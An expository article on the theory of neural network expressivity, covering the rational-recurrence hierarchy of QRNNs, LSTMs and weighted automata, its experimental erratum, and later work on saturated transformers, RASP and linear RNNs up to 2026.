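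A QRNN with a window of two can handle arbitrary text before $a^nb^n$. It can restart its count at 1 whenever an a follows a b, which removes the effect of everything before the current block of a's. A suffix is harder to handle because new symbols must not change the result the QRNN has already computed.

An s-LSTM can preserve the result by using one more cell as a flag. It sets the flag to 1 when its counters show that the string so far has the form $a^nb^n$, then keeps it there with an open forget gate and a closed input gate. On aabbaab, the flag is set after the fourth symbol. On aababab, an a arrives while the count is still 1, and the cell that records an a after a b prevents any later match. The flag must not be set on the empty string, even though all the counters are 0 at that point. The formula printed in the paper omits this condition, but an s-LSTM can meet it with a cell that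 records whether reading has begun.

A second QRNN layer also works. The first layer records whether the string began with a b and how often an a has followed a b. The second layer keeps a count until an a first follows a b. It adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, unless the string began with a b, in which case it adds 1 for every symbol. A linear decoder then accepts if the count is 0 or less. The second layer can count this way because its gates depend on the first layer's states, which can carry information from far outside the window. The construction also accepts the empty string, so Merrill and colleagues stated the theorem for the language with the empty string added.

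Merrill et al. attributed the one-layer QRNN's failure to its lack of counter awareness, but recognising this language does not require counter awareness. A counter machine that never tests its counter can use its finite state to track which block it is in, counting up through the first block of a's and down through the first block of b's, then stopping the count. Such a counter is rational, so a WFA with a linear decoder can recognise the language too. A more exact explanation is that a one-layer QRNN's gates cannot depend on anything older than the window. The language therefore separates the LSTM from the QRNN, but not from rational models in general.

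| Model | Decoder | No more a's than b's | $a^nb^n$ | $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-QRNN | linear | yes | no | no |
| s-QRNN | two-layer | yes | yes | no |
| Two-layer s-QRNN | linear | yes | yes | yes, with the empty string added |
| s-LSTM | linear | yes | yes | yes |
| WFA | linear | yes | yes | yes |

Merrill and colleagues also considered a decoder that can run any computer program on the final state. With this decoder, a WFA can recognise any language that a Turing machine can, because the WFA can encode each string as a different number and the decoder can do the remaining computation. For example, the WFA can read a's and b's as the digits 1 and 2 in base 3. An s-QRNN cannot do this, because it has too few states to give every string a different one. However, an s-LSTM has memory of the same order and still recognises $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$, so limited memory does not explain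 the suffix attack.

### The training experiments

These theorems all concern saturated networks, and an ordinary QRNN need not satisfy their assumptions. With a forget gate of ½, for instance, recent symbols weigh more than old ones, so the state depends on the order of the symbols. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks to see whether they would show the same differences. They compared an LSTM, a one-layer QRNN and a two-layer QRNN, each with a linear decoder, and a one-layer QRNN with a two-layer decoder. They trained no GRU or Elman RNN, so the experiments do not test the hierarchy's constant-memory class.

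The training set for each language had 100,000 strings of up to 64 symbols. After every symbol, the network predicted whether the string so far belonged to the language, so it received much more feedback than it would have from one label per string. Training lasted at most 100 passes through the data and ended early if results on separate validation strings stopped improving. The test sets had 10,000 strings each, at lengths of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

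One language was $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$. Half of the strings in its dataset were random, and the other half began with $a^nb^n$ for a random n between 0 and 32, followed by random symbols. The other language, $L_5$, contains every string in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5. It replaced $a^nb^n$ because random strings almost never belong to that language. The theory makes the same predictions for $L_5$ as for $a^nb^n$. An s-QRNN with a linear decoder should fail because a linear function can't go from negative to positive and back, while a two-layer decoder can test the upper and lower limits separately.

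Even $L_5$ becomes unbalanced on long strings. About 47% of random strings of 64 symbols belong to it, but only about 9% of those with 2,048 symbols do. A network that rejected every string of 2,048 symbols would therefore classify about 91% of them correctly. Accuracy at each length is meaningful only when compared with the score for always giving the more common answer, which Merrill and colleagues included as a baseline.

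The first results seemed to agree with the theory on every point. On $L_5$, the one-layer QRNN with a linear decoder did not reach full accuracy even at length 64. The other three networks learned the language at that length, and the LSTM did best on longer strings. On $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$, the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN made no errors at length 64, while the one-layer QRNN did no better than the baseline at any length, with either decoder. Merrill wrote in a blog post, *Summary of the ACL 2020 paper*, that the theory had correctly predicted the outcome in every case.

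### The erratum

The experiments mistakenly used QRNNs with tied gates (i = 1 − f), which Bradbury and colleagues called fo-pooling, instead of the separate input gate that the theorems assume. The paper's September 2020 version has an erratum, which acknowledges the computer scientist David Chiang's help in finding the mistakes. The paper's proceedings record lists no correction.

The mistake is more serious than a weaker baseline would be, because it changes what the theory predicts. With tied gates, a saturated cell cannot count, for the same reason that a GRU unit cannot. A second layer or a stronger decoder does not change that, so the theory predicted that all three QRNN set-ups would fail on both languages. But the two-layer QRNN had made no errors on $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ at length 64, and both it and the QRNN with a two-layer decoder had learned $L_5$ at that length. The results had seemed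 to agree with the theory, but the predictions were for a different network, which had not been trained.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the experiments with the intended QRNN:

| Language | First runs, tied gates | Rerun, separate gates |
|---|---|---|
| $L_5$ | QRNN with linear decoder below 100% at length 64; the others learned it | all four at 100% at length 64; QRNN with linear decoder declined soonest on longer strings |
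| $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ | LSTM and two-layer QRNN perfect at length 64; one-layer QRNN at the baseline | LSTM and two-layer QRNN similar at all lengths; one-layer QRNN worse with either decoder |

The order of the networks still fits the theory, but the QRNN with a linear decoder now scores perfectly on $L_5$ at length 64, which does not directly fit it. The erratum argues that accuracy on longer strings better indicates whether a network has learned the language. This changes the standard after the fact, since the original paper had treated the QRNN's imperfect score at length 64 as confirmation of the theory.

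The erratum's argument starts from the fact that a network needs to know only #a − #b to recognise $L_5$. On random strings, this difference follows a random walk, moving up or down by 1 at each symbol. At length 64 it seldom gets far from 0, so a network could do well by memorising a limited range of differences. The erratum gives the variance of the difference as n/4 and concludes that about 95% of strings of length 64 end within 8 of zero. However, n/4 is the variance of #a alone. The variance of #a − #b is n, so the standard deviation at length 64 is 8. Only about 74% of strings end within 8 of zero, and about 97% end within 16.

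The argument still holds after the correction. A finite automaton that can track the difference only while it stays between −20 and 20 cannot count in general, but it would score almost perfectly at the training length of 64 symbols, because fewer than 2% of random strings that long ever leave the range. At 2,048 symbols, more than 99% do. The tied-gate networks in the first runs similarly passed at length 64 without a saturated solution that would work at every length.

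The same reasoning applies less well to $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$. If the longer test strings followed the published recipe, n never exceeded 32 in the half that began with $a^nb^n$. These strings tested whether a network could preserve an early result through a long suffix, but hardly tested whether it could count higher than in training. The test is still relevant because, according to the suffix attack, an s-QRNN cannot preserve such a result.

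A network may also fail on longer strings for reasons other than a lack of expressive power. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes an LSTM with hand-set weights that recognises $a^nb^n$ perfectly, although the LSTM trained in 2018 eventually failed. A network can also fail because training did not expose it to the states that long inputs produce. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) reports this problem in newer recurrent networks such as Mamba-2. Some of these networks did badly beyond their training length of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but could handle 128,000 after 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget. The extra steps started from more varied states and left the architecture unchanged.

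A decline at 2,048 symbols is therefore weak evidence about any single network, and comparisons between networks trained in the same way are more informative. The most useful comparison is between the one-layer QRNN with a two-layer decoder and the two-layer QRNN with a linear decoder on $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$. Each adds one layer to the basic QRNN, but only the added recurrent layer can act while the network is still reading the string. In the rerun, the two-layer QRNN performed about as well as the LSTM and the one-layer QRNN did not, as the theory predicts.

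## Uses and tests of the hierarchy from 2021 to 2026

The hierarchy ranks saturated networks, but the 2020 experiments tested it only indirectly, by measuring the accuracy of ordinary networks on two languages. A more direct test is whether training drives a network's weights towards the saturated limit. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined this in transformers in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. They used the hierarchy paper's definition of saturation and took up its conjecture that the tasks a saturated network can do are roughly those that gradient descent can teach an ordinary one.

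### Whether training saturates a transformer

Merrill and colleagues tracked the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) through 104 saved versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. They found that the norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the direction of the weights changed less and less. They also proved that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, up to a constant factor, the network approaches a saturated one.

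To measure how close trained networks come, Merrill and colleagues multiplied the weights by 1,000 and compared the networks' internal vectors before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Over 100 English sentences, the average was at least 0.9 in the final layers of the language models T5 and XLNet. In RoBERTa, it was 0.65 in the final layer and 0.94 one layer earlier. Networks with random weights scored about 0, except for T5. Small transformers that they trained themselves, with 38 million parameters, reached 1.00.

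In those small models, the attention heads also fell into the two kinds that saturation allows. Some attended to about one position, which lets a head retrieve the best match. Others attended to about 41 positions, roughly the average number available, which gives an average over the whole text so far that a network can use to count.

These measurements show a tendency towards saturation, but they do not show that training reaches it. If the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps, making the weights 1,000 times larger takes a million times as many steps. Cosine similarity also misses small errors that add up, like those that made the LSTM counters of 2018 drift. For LSTMs, Merrill and colleagues could cite Shibata and colleagues, who in 2020 found nearly saturated, counter-like states in networks trained on natural language. El-Naggar and colleagues, however, found few fully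 open or shut gates in LSTMs trained on brackets.

### Transformers as circuits and as programs

The next work on saturation compared networks with circuits instead of automata. A Boolean circuit computes its answer through layers of simple gates, and its depth is the number of layers. Earlier work had shown that constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates can simulate transformers with hard attention, in which each head looks at exactly one position. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, showed that saturated attention can do more. A head that averages over all positions can tell whether a string has more a's than b's, which AND/OR circuits of constant depth and reasonable size cannot do. They also proved that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can simulate a saturated transformer if its values are floating-point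 numbers. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰.

That upper limit no longer depends on saturation. As Mohri notes, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) and Chiang (2024) placed transformers with ordinary soft attention in TC⁰ too. Saturation was a step towards the current theory of transformers, which mostly relies on assumptions about numerical precision instead.

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had co-written the 2020 paper, described transformers by a small programming language, RASP, instead of a class of automata. Its two main operations imitate an attention head. *Select* chooses which positions each position looks at, and *aggregate* averages the values there. To compute the share of a's in a string, a program selects every position and averages a value that is 1 for an a and 0 for anything else. To reverse a string, each position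 selects its mirror image. A RASP program shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs to carry it out. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained transformers on several such tasks, RASP helped to predict the numbers required. The learned attention patterns matched the programs to varying degrees and, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out, only partly for reversal.

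RASP averages over the positions it selects, as saturated attention does when several positions tie. It is otherwise a separate project and does not rank architectures by memory or rational recurrence. Lindner and colleagues' compiler Tracr (2023) turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version, RASP-L, to study which tasks transformers learn in a way that works on longer inputs. By 2026, a counting-based relative called C-RASP had become a common yardstick. According to Mohri, transformers often fail to learn robust solutions to tasks that C-RASP cannot express, such as modular counting.

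### Linear RNNs and what they give up for speed

Rational recurrence became relevant again when designers returned to RNNs with a linear update:

$$S_t=A(x_t)\,S_{t-1}+b(x_t)$$

The matrix A and the term b depend on the current input but not on the old state. The QRNN's memory cells follow the same pattern, with a diagonal A. Matrix products can be grouped freely, so a computer can multiply eight matrices in three rounds, first as four pairs, then two, then one. This method doesn't work when a tanh is applied to the old state.

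In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues asked what a network loses in exchange. They placed each kind of network in a class of problems:

| Class | Problems solvable by | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | constant-depth circuits with majority gates | transformers and Mamba (upper limit) |
| NC¹ | circuits of two-input logic gates, with depth of order log n | linear RNNs whose A reorders and rescales the state |
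| PNC¹ | circuits that add and multiply numbers, with depth of order log n, and accept if the result is positive | RWKV-7 and DeltaNet |
| L | a computer with working memory of order log n bits | nonlinear RNNs with precision of order log n bits |
| P | a computer in polynomial time | nonlinear RNNs with polynomially many bits |

Each class contains the one above it. In every row below the first, the networks can solve only problems in their class, including one of its hardest. A circuit's depth determines its running time on ideal parallel hardware. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20, while the best known circuits for L have a depth of order (log n)², or 256 to 400. The depth for PNC¹ exceeds log n by only a small factor, which Merrill and colleagues put at 3.

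Unlike the RNNs in the 2020 paper, the nonlinear RNNs in the table update their state with a small feedforward network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0 and have no upper limit. They can therefore hold counters, which a saturated Elman RNN cannot do.

Merrill and colleagues used a graph problem to separate linear from nonlinear RNNs. The input gives a start node, a list of arrows between numbered nodes, and a target node, and the task is to decide whether the arrows lead from the start to the target. Each node has at most one outgoing arrow, arrows lead to higher numbers, and the list is sorted by the node each arrow leaves. Node numbers are written in unary, so 3 is a run of three symbols.

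A counter machine can solve this in one pass by keeping the current node in a counter. Suppose the start is 2, the arrows are 1→3, 2→4 and 4→5, and the target is 5. The machine reads the 1 of the first arrow and lowers the counter from 2 to 1. Because the result is not 0, the arrow does not start at the current node, and the machine restores the counter to 2. The second arrow lowers the counter to 0, so the machine follows that arrow and raises the counter to 4. The third arrow takes it to 5 in the same way, which matches the target. Each decision depends on testing whether the counter is zero, the counter awareness that separated the LSTM from rational networks in 2020. Merrill and colleagues proved that a one-layer nonlinear RNN can simulate any such machine.

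The problem is among the hardest in L. If a linear RNN could solve it, every problem in L would have circuits of nearly logarithmic depth. The separation therefore depends on the unproved assumption that at least one problem in L has no such circuits.

A network in the table also cannot always do everything the networks above it can. The machines that define L can reread their input, but an RNN reads its input once. With precision of order log n bits, an RNN has too few states to recognise palindromes, even with a marker in the middle. A WFA with a threshold can recognise them by reading the first half and the reversed second half as numbers in base 3 and outputting 0.5 minus the square of their difference. The newer ranking is therefore compatible with the 2020 finding that LSTMs and WFAs each compute things the other cannot.

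### A proof about one linear layer

Merrill and colleagues gave a further proof for a single linear layer, using the 2020 hierarchy paper's tools and no unproved assumption. They cited its Theorem 4 for the claim that a WFA can simulate the layer. They considered graphs with no arrows, where the answer is 1 if the start equals the target and 0 otherwise. With starts as rows and targets as columns, the Hankel block has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its rank grows with its size, so no WFA can compute the answer, and neither can the layer.

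Theorem 4 is about counter machines that cannot read their counters, not linear RNNs. The claim about linear RNNs is still correct, because appending a constant 1 to the state turns the layer's update into multiplication by one fixed matrix per symbol, as in a WFA.

The proof shows less than the statement that no WFA can "recognize" the problem suggests. A WFA can compute 0.5 − (s − t)² for a start s and a target t, which is positive only when the two are equal. A linear layer followed by a threshold therefore gives the right answer on the inputs used in the proof. Like the 2020 argument about the QRNN, this one limits what the state itself can compute, but not what a decoder can recover from it. Only the conditional result covers layers with a threshold.

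The construction that lets four-layer RWKV-7 and DeltaNet networks compute any WFA needs many steps and a large lookup table. Both designs restrict A so that each step takes little computation and changes little of the state. Applying an arbitrary n × n matrix takes 2n steps in RWKV-7 and 8n² + 5n + 1 in DeltaNet, so the network works one block of symbols behind its input. Three layers store recent symbols and look up the next step, and the fourth carries it out. For a two-state WFA, DeltaNet needs 43 steps, and its lookup table must cover every possible run of 86 symbols, or 2⁸⁶ runs with a two-letter alphabet.

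### The 2026 experiments

Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the graph problem and on products of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. Each training set had 70,000 examples of sizes 1 to 100. They tested on 10,000 examples from each of the size ranges 1–100, 101–200 and 201–300.

| Network | Graph problem | Matrix products modulo a prime | Integer matrix products |
|---|---|---|---|
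| Nonlinear RNN | near-perfect at all sizes | near-perfect up to 100, then a moderate decline | perfect or near-perfect at all sizes |
| RWKV-7, DeltaNet | good up to 100, then a large decline | near-perfect up to 100, then a moderate decline | perfect or near-perfect at all sizes |
| Mamba | good up to 100, then a large decline | poor at all sizes | well below the best, but better on longer inputs |
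| Transformer | good up to 100, then a large decline | poor at all sizes | sharp decline above 100 |

The pattern agrees with the theory, but the graph result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test graphs were easier than the general problem. Merrill and colleagues divided the nodes 0 to n into two groups and joined each node to the next one in its group, so n is reachable from 0 exactly when both are in the same group. The arrow i→i + 1 is missing exactly when i and i + 1 are in different groups, so n is reachable exactly when the number of missing arrows between consecutive nodes is even. Checking this requires only TC⁰, the lowest class in the table. RWKV-7 and DeltaNet therefore failed on larger graphs because they didn't learn a general solution that they could express, not because of the limit proved for linear RNNs.

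The matrix results fit better. With a fixed prime, there are only finitely many possible products, so the task is in NC¹, which is believed to be beyond transformers and Mamba. The integer task was to decide whether one entry of the product was 0, whereas the theorem concerns whether it is positive. Exact zeros should become rarer as products grow, so if the test sets were not balanced at each length, always answering "not zero" would score better on longer inputs. This might explain Mamba's improvement.

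### A weighted automaton inside a transformer

Merrill and colleagues hoped that their results would lead to more expressive rational RNNs. *Rational Transductors* comes close to this idea but does not use the hierarchy directly. Mohri added a WFA-style recurrence to a transformer and fed its state into the transformer's layers. The recurrence is small, typically with 4 to 32 components, and its matrices are learned. Mohri cites the work on saturated transformers and thanks Merrill for comments, but he cites neither the 2020 hierarchy nor *Rational Recurrences*. Both lines of work cite a 2000 paper by Cortes and Mohri on what weighted automata can recognise.

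Mohri's network was more than 99% accurate at counting modulo 5 on strings of 1,000 symbols after training on strings of 40. A standard transformer's accuracy fell to 20%, the level of chance. This comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because the transformer used a separate learned vector for each position and the vectors for positions beyond 40 had never been trained. Mohri's network also got every 1,000-digit sum right after training on addition with 10 to 40 digits.

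Mohri also tested the value of a binary string, the function that no LSTM in the 2020 comparison could compute. On strings of 64 digits, his network's mean squared error was about 0.000000006, compared with 0.084 for an LSTM and a transformer. This does not confirm the 2020 theorem, which depends on the value growing faster than an LSTM cell can, because Mohri divided the values by 2⁶⁴ so that all the targets lay between 0 and 1. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of about 0.083, and remembering only the first digit would reduce that to 0.021. The LSTM could easily have stored one digit, so it failed because of training. Mohri likewise attributed the failure to gradients that vanish over 64 steps.

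### Number formats

Mohri's counting network also drifted slightly at around 1,000 symbols because of rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, and 64-bit arithmetic removed the drift. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, argue that the theory should include details of arithmetic like these. Siegelmann and Sontag found that RNNs are Turing-complete, while Merrill found in 2019 that they can only simulate finite automata. Nowak and colleagues point out that each result is correct under its own assumptions about arithmetic. They also list the 2018 paper by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav among those that assume finite precision without fully specifying the arithmetic.

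Their main example is a state-space model, a type of linear RNN, with a diagonal matrix A whose entries are never negative. It can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers, but modulo none of them with floating-point numbers.

The simplest case is telling whether a run of a's has even or odd length. Each a replaces a component h with ch + b, rounded, where c is at least 0. A larger h never gives a smaller result, so if the first step raises h, no later step can lower it, and if the first step lowers h, no later step can raise it. In a format with finitely many values, h must eventually stop changing, but a parity counter has to alternate forever. Unsigned integers can alternate because they wrap around. In an 8-bit format, 255 + 1 is 0, and adding 128 twice returns any number to its original value.

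This criticism also applies to the 2020 hierarchy. In any fixed number format, every RNN has finitely many states, so the three memory classes become one. The models then differ only in how soon they run out of distinct values. An LSTM cell that adds 1 at each step counts correctly up to 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point, but only up to 256 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The WFA ranks above the LSTM for memory in the hierarchy, but a WFA that stores a binary string as its numeric value in a 32-bit component can distinguish all strings only up to 24 digits long.

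### A GRU that beat an LSTM at counting

One result from 2026 seems to contradict the hierarchy directly. Zhang (2026), in *baseVultra*, compared a new recurrent design with LSTMs and GRUs on several artificial tasks. The networks trained on strings of 8 to 64 symbols. On strings of 129 to 256 symbols in the Counter task, a GRU with 16 units scored 76.1% and an LSTM of the same size scored 69.1%.

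However, Zhang describes the task as modular counting, without giving the modulus. Counting modulo a fixed number needs only a fixed number of states, so the hierarchy predicts no advantage for the LSTM. With 32 units, the GRU scored 100% and the LSTM 99.9%, so the difference between very small networks probably reflects how easily they learn the task.

The names of Zhang's other tasks can also mislead. Every network with 16 units scored 100% on Copy, but the LSTM and GRU scored only about 88% and 91% on the long strings of Delay-2 Copy, so Copy cannot have required them to store a whole string. Perfect scores on Dyck-2, a language of nested brackets of two kinds, do not show that these networks can handle unlimited nesting, because a finite automaton is enough when the depth is limited.
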